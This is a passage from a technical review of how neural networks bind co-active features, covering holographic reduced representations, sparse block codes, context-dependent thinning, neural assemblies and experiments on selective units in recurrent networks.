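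All nine entries of the outer product appear here exactly once. Each element of *t* is the sum of one diagonal of the matrix, where diagonals wrap around at the edges.

To recover *x* from *t*, a later layer applies circular correlation with *c*:

*y*<sub>j</sub> = *c*<sub>0</sub>*t*<sub>j</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>j+1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>N−1</sub>*t*<sub>j+N−1</sub>.

In the three-element case, substituting the values of *t* gives

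*y*<sub>0</sub> = (*c*<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup> + *c*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *c*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)*x*<sub>0</sub> + (*c*<sub>0</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>0</sub>)(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>).

Plate draws the elements of each vector independently at random, with mean 0 and variance 1/*N*. For large *N*, the sum of squares is close to 1 and the remaining terms average zero, so *y*<sub>0</sub> is *x*<sub>0</sub> plus noise.

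Plate's variances imply that this noise is about as large as the signal in each element, however wide the vector is. Extra width helps only when the system compares whole vectors. The dot product, a common measure of similarity, multiplies two vectors element by element and adds up the results. The recovered vector has a dot product of about 1 with the right answer and about 0 with unrelated vectors, and the random variation around these values shrinks as *N* grows. Plate therefore adds a cleanup memory, which stores every vector that the system may need to recover and replaces the noisy result with the most similar one.

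A four-element example shows the steps. Let

red = ½(1, 1, 1, −1), blue = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1),

square = ½(1, −1, 1, 1), triangle = ½(1, 1, −1, 1).

Convolving each colour with its shape, adding the two results and then unbinding blue gives:

| | Red square and blue triangle | Red triangle and blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the four feature vectors | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Sum of the two convolved pairs | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
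| Result of unbinding blue | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Similarity to square | 0 | 2 |
| Similarity to triangle | 1 | 0 |

For the blue triangle, the result (0, 1, 0, 1) is the triangle vector plus an unwanted vector of the same length from the red square. This unwanted vector is crosstalk, the noise that other stored items cause in a readout. Here it has no similarity to either shape, so cleanup correctly chooses triangle. For the blue square, the crosstalk happens to add a second copy of the right answer. The results are this clean because the four vectors are of a special class for which correlation exactly undoes a single convolution. Random vectors with only four elements would often produce errors.

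Plate ran a simulation that encoded short sentences as 512-element vectors. The vector for "Mark ate the fish" was a scaled sum of three parts: a vector for eating, the eater role convolved with Mark, and the eaten role convolved with the fish. Unbinding the eater role gave a vector with a similarity of 0.62 to Mark, 0.47 to John and 0.41 to Paul. John and Paul scored high because every person's vector included the same components for "being" and "person". Plate calculated that a random system of this kind would identify Mark with a probability of at least 0.996 if cleanup chose among four people, and about 0.984 if there were 100 others.

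The sentence vector also has 512 elements, so it can itself fill a role in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Nesting therefore requires no extra units, but it adds noise. When Plate unbound the two roles in succession without cleanup, the result matched Mark only slightly better than Paul (0.27 versus 0.23). Recovering the inner sentence and cleaning it up before looking for the eater restored the original margin, but this works only if the cleanup memory already contains the inner sentence.

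Plate also derived how many pairs a vector can hold. Suppose the cleanup memory contains *V* vectors, and *q* is the acceptable probability of making any error when identifying all the stored pairs. A vector of *N* elements can then hold at least

*N* / (16 ln(*V*<sup>2</sup>/*q*)) − 2

pairs. This guarantee is cautious, and Plate gives a closer approximation based on numerical solutions. The width needed for *m* pairs is about

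*N* ≈ 4.5(*m* + 0.7) ln(*V*/(30*q*<sup>4</sup>)).

With 1,000 vectors in the cleanup memory and a 1% chance of error, five pairs need about 560 elements and ten pairs about 1,060. The guarantee would require about 3,540 elements for ten pairs. Increasing the vocabulary to a million vectors raises the approximate figure for ten pairs only to about 1,390. Width, vocabulary size and the number of items held at once are therefore related much as they are in Rosenfeld and Touretzky's memories.

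These calculations assume that the vectors are random and independent, and that no vector appears in more than one pair. A scene with two red objects breaks the second assumption. The method still works, but errors become more likely. Plate recommends the method for small, cohesive structures and suggests other kinds of memory for long lists.

### Multiplication, XOR and matrices

Holographic reduced representations belong to a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing. Many of these methods replace convolution with a simpler operation. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler multiplies two vectors element by element, which keeps only the diagonal of their outer product. If all elements are 1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector twice restores the original, so binding and unbinding are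 the same operation. For example, (1, −1, −1, 1) times (1, 1, −1, −1) is (1, −1, 1, −1), and multiplying this by (1, −1, −1, 1) again returns (1, 1, −1, −1). Recovery is exact here because the vector holds only one pair, and crosstalk appears only when it also holds others.

Gayler also gives a case in which multiplication alone leaves an ambiguity. Binding "little" to "star" and "red" to "star" and adding the results gives

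little × star + red × star = (little + red) × star.

The same representation fits both a little star beside a red star and a single star that is little and red. To distinguish these cases, Gayler describes each star by roles and fillers, such as "size: little", and multiplies the whole description by its own label. The network can compute the label by rearranging the elements of the description in a fixed way. Two stars with identical descriptions still get the same label, which Gayler considers reasonable.

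For vectors of zeros and ones, the counterpart of this multiplication is XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Neither operation depends on the order of its inputs, so "Mary, John" and "John, Mary" would give the same result. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a version that avoids this by first applying a fixed permutation *P*, a rearrangement of the elements, to one of the vectors:

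*r* = *x* ⊕ *P*(*y*).

Either vector can then be computed from *r* and the other, since *x* = *r* ⊕ *P*(*y*) and *y* = *P*<sup>−1</sup>(*r* ⊕ *x*). Suppose *x* is 1100, *y* is 1010 and *P* moves every bit one place to the right and the last bit to the front. Then *P*(*y*) is 0101 and *r* is 1001. Binding the same two vectors in the opposite order gives 1100.

Additive matrix binding uses no products of activations at all. It represents an ordered pair as

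*r* = *Ax* + *By*,

where *A* and *B* are two fixed matrices, for example random rotations. These turn the two vectors into nearly unrelated directions. A readout can test whether *x* contains a feature *v* by comparing *r* with *Av*, and whether *y* contains it by comparing *r* with *Bv*. Unlike the product methods, it can do this without being given the other member of the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the layer now effectively holds twice as many features, which increases the readout error, and that longer lists make this worse.

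The scheme records order within one pair, but not the pairing when several pairs are added. If *A* is for colours and *B* for shapes, both of the two-object scenes give

*A*(red + blue) + *B*(square + triangle).

Johnston and colleagues' proof of ambiguity covers this kind of sum. The scheme works if each matrix belongs to one object instead of one attribute, because each matrix then acts as a slot for an object. For example, *A*(red + square) + *B*(blue + triangle) differs from *A*(red + triangle) + *B*(blue + square). As with the tensor product, an earlier process has to assign the features to the slots.

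### Dense products and sparse tensor products

Most of these methods use dense vectors, in which nearly every element is non-zero, whereas a top-k layer leaves most of its units at zero. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, showed how the two kinds of code are related. They start with two sparse vectors *a* and *b*, each with *n* entries of which at most *k* are non-zero. Multiplying each by its own random matrix of 1s and −1s, called a codebook, gives two dense vectors *x* = Φ*a* and *y* = Ψ*b*, which have only *N* elements each. When the network binds *x* and *y* by element-wise multiplication, element *i* of the result is

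*x*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>l,j</sub> Φ<sub>il</sub>Ψ<sub>ij</sub>*a*<sub>l</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>.

The sparse vectors enter this sum only through the products *a*<sub>l</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>, which are the entries of their tensor product. So the dense result is the sparse tensor product compressed from *n*<sup>2</sup> numbers to *N*. In the red square example, *a* and *b* are one-hot, and the dense product is a random vector that stands for the conjunctive unit "red and square". Adding the bound vector for a blue triangle is equivalent to activating a second conjunctive unit.

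This equation always holds, but the compressed copy is equivalent to the original only if different tensor products never give the same dense vector. The paper first considers codebooks that are only just good enough to keep all the individual sparse vectors distinct. With such codebooks, some different patterns with as many non-zero entries as the tensor product, which has up to *k*<sup>2</sup>, can give the same dense vector. In the cases that the proof identifies, the two patterns differ in 2*k* + 1 entries of a single column, but two tensor products of these sparse vectors can differ in at most 2*k*. This rules out those cases for tensor products, but it does not prove that recovery always succeeds.

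Frady and colleagues then simulated ten pairs of random codebooks. They compressed 10,000 sparse vectors with each pair and measured the worst distortion in the vectors' lengths. About 40 dense elements were enough for the individual sparse vectors to pass the test for recovery, but the tensor products needed about 140. At widths between these two values, the dense code can preserve both members of a pair and still lose information when it binds them. A combined codebook with fully independent random entries would have needed fewer elements. Because the worst case in a sample may miss rarer failures, 140 is only an estimate for this setting.

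By the same correspondence, adding two dense vectors is equivalent to adding their sparse counterparts, so switching to a dense code does not remove the red square ambiguity. Multiplying each object's vector by its own random key before adding is equivalent to placing the sparse vectors side by side, with separate units for each object. In the simulations, recovering all of these sparse vectors together met the length test at the same width as recovering a single one.

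The result extends to Plate's method because a Fourier transform, which re-expresses a vector as a sum of waves, turns circular convolution into element-wise multiplication. The result also means that any binding operation that returns a sparse vector of the original size has to merge or discard entries of the tensor product. Sparse block codes address this problem.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

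Besides the ambiguity of the set {John, loves, Mary}, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks then in fashion lacked four properties of thought and language. Productivity is the ability to build an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of parts. Systematicity means that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Compositionality means that "Mary" contributes much the same meaning to both thoughts. Inferential coherence means that someone who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R". Kleyko and colleagues find these definitions vague and overlapping, and note that the criticism addressed one early type of network.

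Binding methods use the same Mary vector in both roles, so "Mary-actor" and "Mary-patient" share more than a name. A tensor product represents "John loves Mary" as John ⊗ actor + Mary ⊗ patient, together with a vector for loving. Unbinding the role Mary fills returns her vector, so whatever a later layer has learned about Mary applies in both cases. Any vector that can fill one role can also fill the other without further training.

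Gayler shows that a network can also apply a general rule to such structures in one step. With vectors of 1s and −1s, multiplying "Mary × actor" by "Mary × John" gives "John × actor", because the two copies of Mary cancel. The same multiplication replaces Mary with John in every binding that contains Mary, whatever the role, and turns the other bindings into noise.

Plate's sentence vectors reflect structure as well as vocabulary. In the 512-element simulation, "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.71 to "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 to "The fish saw John", which contains the same words.

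The sum of "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" again fails to show who loves whom if both sentences use the same actor and patient roles. Plate's simulation gives each verb its own roles, such as "lover" and "hater", which resolves this example. But "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" would still share roles, so their sum would be ambiguous. A general solution needs a separate label for each sentence, like Gayler's labels for the two stars. Productivity is also limited in practice, because deeper structures need exponentially more units in Smolensky's method and become noisier in Plate's.

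Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but thought that such a network would add nothing to the theory of the mind. Smolensky agreed that a network that merely carried out symbolic rules would be as brittle as other symbolic programs. He proposed that networks should represent structures such as parse trees but process them by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel. On this view, the symbolic description is useful but does not describe the network's processing step by step.

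The replies show that networks can have systematic structure, which refutes the claim that they cannot. They don't explain as well why human thought is systematic, because in each case the designer supplied the binding operation and chose the roles. The methods don't imply that an ordinary network would learn to use them. Gayler acknowledged the related problem that no vector symbolic system of the time could take arbitrary input and determine which structure to build.

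## Binding operations that keep a code sparse

A layer with a fixed number of active units needs a binding operation whose output is as sparse as its inputs, and the usual products do not meet this requirement. For two random binary patterns in a layer of 1,000 units, each with 10 active, circular convolution forms all 100 products of active units and spreads them across the layer, leaving about 96 units active. Element-wise multiplication keeps only the units active in both patterns, and about nine times in ten there are none. Applying top-k selection afterwards cannot repair either output, because most of the ten units kept from the 96 would be chosen by breaking ties, and an empty vector has no active units to keep.

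To keep the code sparse, a product-based method has to reduce these 100 active products to about 10 active units, and what a later layer can recover depends on which products it keeps.

### Thinning the merged pattern

*Binding and Normalization of Binary Sparse Distributed Representations by Context-Dependent Thinning* (Rachkovskij and Kussul, 2001) describes a way to bind features without pairwise products. The method merges the patterns of an item's features, then removes units until the result is as sparse as a single feature's pattern. The features present determine which units remain.

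Let *z* be the merged pattern, in which a unit is active if any of the features activates it. The procedure rearranges *z* with a fixed random permutation *P*<sub>1</sub> and keeps only the units of *z* that are also active in the rearranged copy. One permutation usually leaves too few units, so the procedure repeats the step with others and pools the survivors:

⟨*z*⟩ = *z* ∧ (*P*<sub>1</sub>*z* ∨ *P*<sub>2</sub>*z* ∨ … ∨ *P*<sub>T</sub>*z*),

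where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In effect, each permutation assigns every unit a partner, and a unit survives if at least one of its partners is active.

Suppose a layer has eight units. Red activates units 1 and 2, blue 3 and 4, square 5 and 6, and triangle 7 and 8. A single permutation swaps unit 1 with 5, 2 with 7, 3 with 8, and 4 with 6.

| Item | Merged pattern | After thinning |
|---|---|---|
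| Red square | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Blue triangle | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 3, 8 |
| Red triangle | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2, 7 |
| Blue square | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 6 |

A red square beside a blue triangle now activates units 1, 3, 5 and 8, while the scene with the colors swapped activates 2, 4, 6 and 7. As with the tensor product, the network has to bind each item's features before merging the items. The two sets of units are completely separate only because the permutation suits this example. Random permutations separate the pairings statistically, and only in wide layers.

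The number of permutations sets the strength of the binding. With very many permutations, every unit has an active partner, so the procedure returns the merged pattern with no binding. *Efficient Context-Preserving Encoding and Decoding of Compositional Structures Using Sparse Binary Representations* (2025) derives the number needed to restore the original sparsity. If each feature activates 2% of the units, the formula gives about 17 permutations for two features, but fewer than five for four or more. In simulations with two to ten features, the procedure overshot its 2% target, leaving between 2% and 3.8% of the units active. A subtractive version, which removes units with active partners instead of keeping them, left 1.65% to 2% active but took longer. Combining the two left between 1.8% and 2.1% active.

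A thinned pattern still resembles each of its features because it contains some of that feature's units. Rachkovskij and Kussul count this as an advantage, because a reader can compare two complex structures by the overlap of their patterns without taking either apart. But no simple operation returns "red" when given the red square and "square". Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, point out that the reader has to search through the known features instead, and repeat the search at each level of a nested structure. To find the colour of the square in the pattern 1, 3, 5, 8, a reader could thin "red square" and "blue square" and check which result the pattern contains. This takes more computation as the number of candidates grows.

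Like plain XOR, thinning gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs. To encode order, the 2025 method first applies a different permutation to the component in each position. A decoder reverses the permutation for a position and looks for the known component with the most overlap. With 2,000 units and six components, each component keeps six or seven of its 40 units, and the paper gives the chance of a false match with any one wrong candidate as 2.7 in 10,000. A vocabulary of 10,000 would produce two or three false matches per position, which the decoder has to rank against the right one. Doubling the layer to 4,000 units lowers the chance per candidate to about 2 in 10 million.

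### Sampling the tensor product

Frady and colleagues developed a method that keeps the pairwise products but computes only a sample of them. They call it sparsity-preserving tensor projection. Each output unit *l* monitors a fixed set of pairs, each consisting of one unit from pattern *a* and one from pattern *b*, and becomes active if enough of its pairs have both members active:

(*a* ∘ *b*)<sub>l</sub> = *H*(Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *W*<sup>l</sup><sub>ij</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub> − θ).

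Here *W*<sup>l</sup><sub>ij</sub> is 1 if output unit *l* monitors the pair (*i*, *j*) and 0 otherwise, θ is the threshold, and *H* gives 1 if the sum reaches θ and 0 otherwise.

The number of pairs per output unit controls the sparsity. With a threshold of 1, each output unit should monitor about *N*/*k* pairs. In the 1,000-unit layer, that is 100 pairs out of a possible million. Both members of a given pair are active with probability 1 in 10,000, so an output unit becomes active about 1% of the time, which gives the required ten active units on average. The actual number varies with the inputs, but in simulations with 20, 50, 100 and 200 active units, this variation shrank as the number of active units grew.

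To unbind, the network applies the same operation to the bound pattern and one of the original patterns. Frady and colleagues found that this works best if the connections are symmetric: if output unit *l* monitors the pair (*i*, *j*), then unit *i* should monitor the pair (*j*, *l*) during unbinding. Even then, some information is missing, because the ten output units reflect only about ten of the 100 active products, sampled without regard to which input units they involve. With random sampling, each active input unit has about a 37% chance of appearing in none of the sampled products, in which case no later step can recover it from the bound pattern. The loss persisted with every threshold and sampling scheme the researchers tried.

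### One active unit per block

Sparse block codes avoid this loss by dividing the layer into *k* blocks of equal size and allowing only patterns with exactly one active unit in each block. Laiho, Poikonen and colleagues (2015) showed in *High-dimensional computing with sparse vectors* that such vectors support the main operations of holographic reduced representations. Binding applies circular convolution to each pair of corresponding blocks. Since each block contains a single 1, this adds the positions of the two active units, wrapping around at the end of the block.

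Consider a code with three blocks of four units, numbered 0 to 3 in each block. Let red be *a* = (1, 3, 0), so unit 1 is active in the first block, unit 3 in the second and unit 0 in the third. Let square be *b* = (2, 2, 1). Adding the positions gives (3, 5, 1), which becomes (3, 1, 1) because 5 wraps around to 1. Subtracting *b* gives (1, −1, 0), and −1 wraps around to 3, which recovers red, (1, 3, 0), exactly.

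Adding a blue triangle puts two active units in each block:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue triangle | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Both pairs together | 0 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| One winner per block | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A later layer can still find the colour of the square when all six units are active. It subtracts the positions for square, which leaves 1 and 2 in the first block, 0 and 3 in the second, and 0 and 2 in the third. Red matches in all three blocks and blue in only one.

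The pattern is now twice as dense as a single item. Kleyko and colleagues describe restoring the block structure by keeping only the strongest unit in each block and breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the highest position. Here this gives (3, 2, 3), which retains one of the red square's three units and two of the blue triangle's. Subtracting the positions for square gives (1, 0, 2), which matches red in one block and blue in one block, so the square's colour is lost. Subtracting those for triangle gives (3, 1, 2), which matches blue in two blocks and red in none, so the triangle's colour can still be recovered.

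More blocks make the loss easier to tolerate, up to a point. With ten blocks of 100 units, two equally strong pairs each keep about half the blocks. After unbinding, the correct colour matches about five blocks, and an unrelated colour matches almost none. Binding does not relax the limit on activity, so with ten pairs the correct colour matches only about 1.4 blocks on average. If there are 1,000 other colours, about 96 match at least one block by chance, so the readout usually fails.

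### What simulations show about information loss

Frady and colleagues compared four methods at a range of sparsity levels. They bound two vectors, added 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 other items to the result, unbound it, and measured the correlation between the recovered vector and the original. Element-wise multiplication did best on dense vectors but very poorly on sparse ones. The performance of each of the other three methods varied little with sparsity. Circular convolution and tensor projection lost some information at every level, while block-wise convolution gave the highest correlations.

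Binding a single pair of block codes loses no information. Tensor projection and block codes both reduce about *k*<sup>2</sup> active products to about *k*, but the block structure guarantees that every active input unit takes part in exactly one of the surviving products. In each block, the sum and one input's position are enough to work out the other input's position. When the layer holds several pairs, crosstalk occurs, as in the dense methods.

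The block structure also reduces the number of available patterns. A general code with *k* of *N* units active can carry log<sub>2</sub>(*N* choose *k*) bits, compared with *k* log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*k*) bits for a block code. With 10 of 1,000 units active, the capacities are about 78 and 66 bits, a modest loss. With 200 active, they are about 717 and 464 bits, a loss of more than a third. The loss is therefore smallest for very sparse codes, which top-k layers are meant to produce.

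Schlegel and colleagues tested how wide a vector must be to hold 15 bound pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 random vectors. Holographic reduced representations needed about 520 elements. A sparse code that shifts each block by its own amount, much like the block codes here, needed about 410, and one that shifts the whole vector by a single amount needed 570. To hold 15 single vectors without binding, the holographic method needed 510 elements and each sparse code needed only 320, so binding increased the required width more for the sparse codes.

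This comparison favours sparse codes less than it seems to, because the sparse vectors did not stay sparse. The experiment merged the pairs with "or" and did not thin the result. In a layer of 410 units, each pair activates about 20, so 15 pairs activate more than half of them. A layer limited to 20 active units would have to discard most of this pattern.

Block codes have also performed well in applications that allow such merging. Frady and colleagues used them to answer "What is the dollar of Mexico?" from two records that bind each country's name, capital and currency to their roles. Unbinding one record from the other gives a vector that maps dollar to peso, among other things. If each record has *R* pairs, the vector has *R*<sup>2</sup> terms, only *R* of them useful, so the noise grows quickly with the size of the records. On 121 classification datasets, networks with block codes and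 with dense codes both averaged 80% accuracy, but the block codes used about 500 units on average and the dense codes about 750.

### Assemblies with a cap on firing

In some theories of the brain, a network binds by growing connections between groups of neurons instead of multiplying their activity. *A model for structured information representation in neural networks* (Müller, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2016) simulates this for sentences such as "The truck hit the ball". The model has a content space, where each word has its own assembly of neurons, and a variable space for each role, such as agent or patient. Strong inhibition silences the variable spaces by default. To bind "truck" to the agent role, the model lifts the inhibition on the agent space while the "truck" assembly is active.

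In the simulation, the content space had 1,000 excitatory neurons and the variable space 2,000, with a 10% chance of a connection between any two. Training on five input patterns produced five assemblies, each representing a word and typically containing 50 to 90 neurons. When the researchers lifted the inhibition on the variable space, some of its neurons began to fire in response to the active word. Within one second, a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together turned these neurons into a new assembly linked to the word in both directions. The new assembly acts as a pointer to the word, and its neurons stay more excitable for several seconds. In one test, the researchers waited five seconds and lifted the inhibition again without any input. The recently active assembly fired and reactivated the word.

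Inhibition keeps activity sparse in this model but does not fix the exact number of active neurons. The Assembly Calculus, a later and more abstract framework by Papadimitriou and others, fixes this number with a top-k operation called the *k*-cap. At each step, only the *k* neurons with the largest total input in each area fire. *Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions* (2021) describes this rule as an abstraction of inhibition in the brain. If an assembly in one area fires repeatedly, it drives a changing set of *k* neurons in a second area. *Center-Embedding and Constituency in the Brain* (2022) explains that this produces a new, densely connected assembly there, and that activity in either assembly then triggers the other. Proofs for random networks show that this works with high probability.

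These models partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that "Mary-actor" and "Mary-patient" share only a name. The two role assemblies consist of different neurons, but both connect to the same "Mary" assembly, so a network can retrieve that assembly from either. The binding depends on location, because each role has its own area. With a cap of *k*, an area has room for only one complete assembly at a time. "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" has two agents, so it needs more areas or a network that processes the clauses one after the other.

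The models also leave a hard step to some outside process. Müller and colleagues say they do not investigate how the brain decides which variable space to release, which amounts to deciding whether a word is the agent or the patient. *A Biologically Plausible Parser* (2021) used the Assembly Calculus to parse sentences by inhibiting and releasing areas in this way, but *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) notes that its word assemblies were defined in advance.

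### What a trained top-k layer would need

Frady and colleagues write that sparse binding requires multiplication or the detection of coincidences, which they consider beyond standard neural networks. This is true of a single layer of weighted sums, but a hidden layer can detect coincidences between on/off units. A hidden unit that receives both members of a pair and has a threshold between 1 and 2 responds only if both are active. But tensor projection and block-wise convolution each need many such units, about *N*<sup>2</sup>/*k*, or 100,000 for a layer of 1,000 units with 10 active. A layer that can multiply activations directly does not need these hidden units.

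Thinning would be easier to build. If the network has already merged an item's features into an on/off pattern *z*, each output unit can receive input from its own unit in *z* with weight *T* and from each of its *T* partners with weight 1. A threshold of *T* + 1 then reproduces the formula exactly. A top-k operation could replace the threshold. It would keep the *k* units of *z* with the largest number of active partners, which would give exactly the right sparsity.

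A block code needs one active unit in each block. An ordinary top-k layer selects its winners from the whole layer, so it can keep two units in one block and none in another. A block with no active unit carries no information about the pair. To bind block codes, the layer would need *k* separate competitions, one per block and each with one winner, and connections that implement addition within each block.

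The designers of all three methods supplied the permutations, sampling patterns or blocks, as well as the initial separation of the items, and did not test whether training would produce them. Frady and colleagues describe learning sparse representations suitable for these operations as an open challenge.

*The Art of Not Forgetting* (Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula, 2026) combines binding and top-k selection in a network that learns, although it does not learn the binding. The network processes text one byte at a time. Each byte has two random vectors, one for use as the previous byte and one for use as the current byte. The network multiplies the previous byte's vector by the current byte's vector, element by element, and keeps the *k* largest results. The input vectors are dense, so the product does not vanish as it would with sparse ones. To bind two of the resulting sparse codes at a second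 level, the network first passes each through a random matrix, which spreads its activity over many units again, and then multiplies and selects as before.

The random vectors and matrices stay fixed, so each of the 65,536 possible byte pairs always has the same sparse code. Training changes other parts of the network, mainly the readout, using local rules instead of backpropagation. When Atmuri and colleagues trained the network on 15 kinds of text in sequence, it forgot 15 to 19 times less than a Transformer of matched size with a standard safeguard against forgetting, but it predicted text much less accurately. They did not test unbinding or whether the network could keep two simultaneous pairs apart. The first-level code represents only one pair of bytes at a time, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether training would lead a top-k layer to bind several items at once.

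## Experiments on small networks trained to represent several items

When a network learns its own code, the need to distinguish co-active items may change what its units respond to. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argued that this need produces selective units, which respond to one word or letter and little else. If so, the code in a top-k layer trained on several items at once might become much less ambiguous during training. Later experiments have weakened that conclusion.

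### Networks that remember lists of words

Martin (2021) describes the set-up of the 2014 study in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. The network had a hidden layer of 200 units with recurrent connections, so the layer's activity depended partly on its previous state. The network received a list of words one at a time. After the last word, it had to activate the output units for all the words together, so the hidden layer had to hold the whole list at once.

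Every word consisted of one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants. The vocabulary contained either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words. In the hardest input format, each letter activated three input units, and even words with no letters in common could share units. Two easier formats gave each letter, or each word, its own input unit. Each network trained on lists of a single length, either one, three, five or seven words. The one-word lists were the control, because a network that never holds two words at once cannot confuse them.

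After training, the researchers presented single words and recorded the activation of every hidden unit. They measured a unit's selectivity for a word as the gap between its activation for that word and the closest activation for any other word. If a unit's activation is 0.8 for "ban" and the next highest is 0.25, its selectivity for "ban" is 0.55. For a letter, they measured the gap between the lowest activation for any word with the letter and the highest for any word without it. A unit that switches off for one word or letter can also count as selective. The researchers called a unit localist, meaning dedicated to one word or letter, if the gap exceeded 0.5.

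With 30 words, every network learned the task perfectly, and the number of localist units rose with the length of the lists and the overlap in the input. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a localist unit. With 300 words there were more words than hidden units, and no unit was localist for a word. Units for letters appeared instead:

| Words per list (300-word vocabulary) | Approximate accuracy | Localist letter units |
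|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

Bowers and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn selective codes when they have to represent several items at once, and suggested that the same requirement helps explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective.

The letter units can't be the whole solution, because on their own they form a factorised code. Seven randomly drawn words contain about five different letters in each position, so about 40 other words in the vocabulary could be spelled with those letters in the same positions and would be ghosts. Less selective units must therefore carry the information about which letters belong together, though the network usually failed at seven words.

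### Can a distributed code do the same job?

Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Short-term memory for serial order*, had already trained a recurrent network of 200 hidden units to repeat lists of letters in order. They presented evidence that its code was distributed, with each unit contributing to the patterns for many items. They accepted that overlapping patterns can be ambiguous, but argued that training biases the network towards the sequences most likely in its experience, which is usually enough to choose the right one.

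This bias should make anything new harder to recall. Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009) criticised the model in *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models*. In their simulations, a similar network recalled lists of familiar letters but almost always failed if a list contained a letter it had not been trained on. Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that trained on 999 of 1,000 possible syllables and could then recall the missing one. Bowers and colleagues found that training on 500 of 600 syllables was also enough. These results showed that such networks can generalise, but not whether they do so with distributed codes.

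In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained networks to recall lists of up to nine words in order, stopping when a network recalled half of its six-word lists correctly. A network trained on a 30-word vocabulary failed almost completely on new words and had no localist letter units. A network trained on 300 words recalled new words almost as well as familiar ones, and 14 of its units were localist for a letter. The average across five repetitions was 12.4 such units.

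A second set of networks learned the same vocabularies one word at a time. They generalised much better than the earlier networks, although none had localist units. With 30 words, the network got 59% of new words right as soon as it had mastered the familiar ones, and 81% after further training. The small vocabulary alone therefore did not cause the earlier failure, and having to hold several words at once also contributed. The researchers propose that a network with a distributed code can handle a small vocabulary by choosing the familiar words that best fit the merged pattern, which rules out new words. When the vocabulary is large, too many familiar combinations fit, and letter units become the better solution.

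They also tested whether selective units appear simply because a task is hard. They reduced the hidden layer in steps from 200 units to ten while still training on single words. The smallest network needed 10 million trials, 500 times as many as the largest network needed for the 30-word vocabulary. Yet no unit in any of these networks reached the 0.5 threshold.

The results count against a strong reading of the 2014 title. The network with the 30-word vocabulary overcame the superposition catastrophe for familiar words without localist units, so selectivity is at most one of several solutions. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that distributed codes can support recall in models that activate one item at a time, for example by storing the list in connection strengths or by alternating rapidly between items. They think these models avoid the ambiguity rather than resolve it.

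The network relied on some single units more than others. When the researchers removed a unit that was selectively active for a letter, the network failed on about 25% of the words with that letter and almost none of the others. Removing one of the two units for "i" caused failure on every word with an "i", but removing the other had no effect. Martin takes such partial losses as a sign that the selective units are part of a wider distributed code. In the 2015 study, the researchers also acknowledge that the network probably had some distributed code for "x" alongside its one selective unit.

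A typical word strongly activated 20% of the hidden units in the small-vocabulary network and 14% in the large-vocabulary network. Sparsity hardly changed, but the number of localist units rose from none to 14. A top-k layer controls how many units are active for an item but does not directly control how many items each unit responds to, so lowering *k* does not necessarily produce selective units.

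### A failed replication

Martin repeated the 2014 experiment using the hardest input format, with five networks for each combination of vocabulary and list length. No unit in any of the trained networks reached a selectivity of 0.5, so Martin also counted units with a selectivity of at least 0.1 for words or above 0 for letters. List length still had no significant effect, and networks that held one word at a time had about as many selective units as networks that held seven.

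The results below are for seven-word lists and the 300-word vocabulary. The counts are averages for the first word in the list, which is the closest match to how the 2014 study measured its units.

| Network | Lists fully correct | Word-selective units | Letter-selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 study (gap above 0.5) | about 20% | 0 | 28 |
| Martin, small initial weights | 29% | 1.8 | 1 |
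| Martin, large initial weights | 36% | 5.6 | 0 |
| Martin, LSTM | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has learned gates that control what each unit stores and releases, is the clearest evidence against the need for selective units. It solved the hardest version of the task without any units that met even the loose criteria for selectivity. Nearly all the lists in its test must have been new combinations, because there are about 40 trillion possible sets of seven words and each LSTM trained on roughly 23 million lists. However, Martin measured the units' outputs and not their internal gates, so the analysis could have missed selective storage inside the units.

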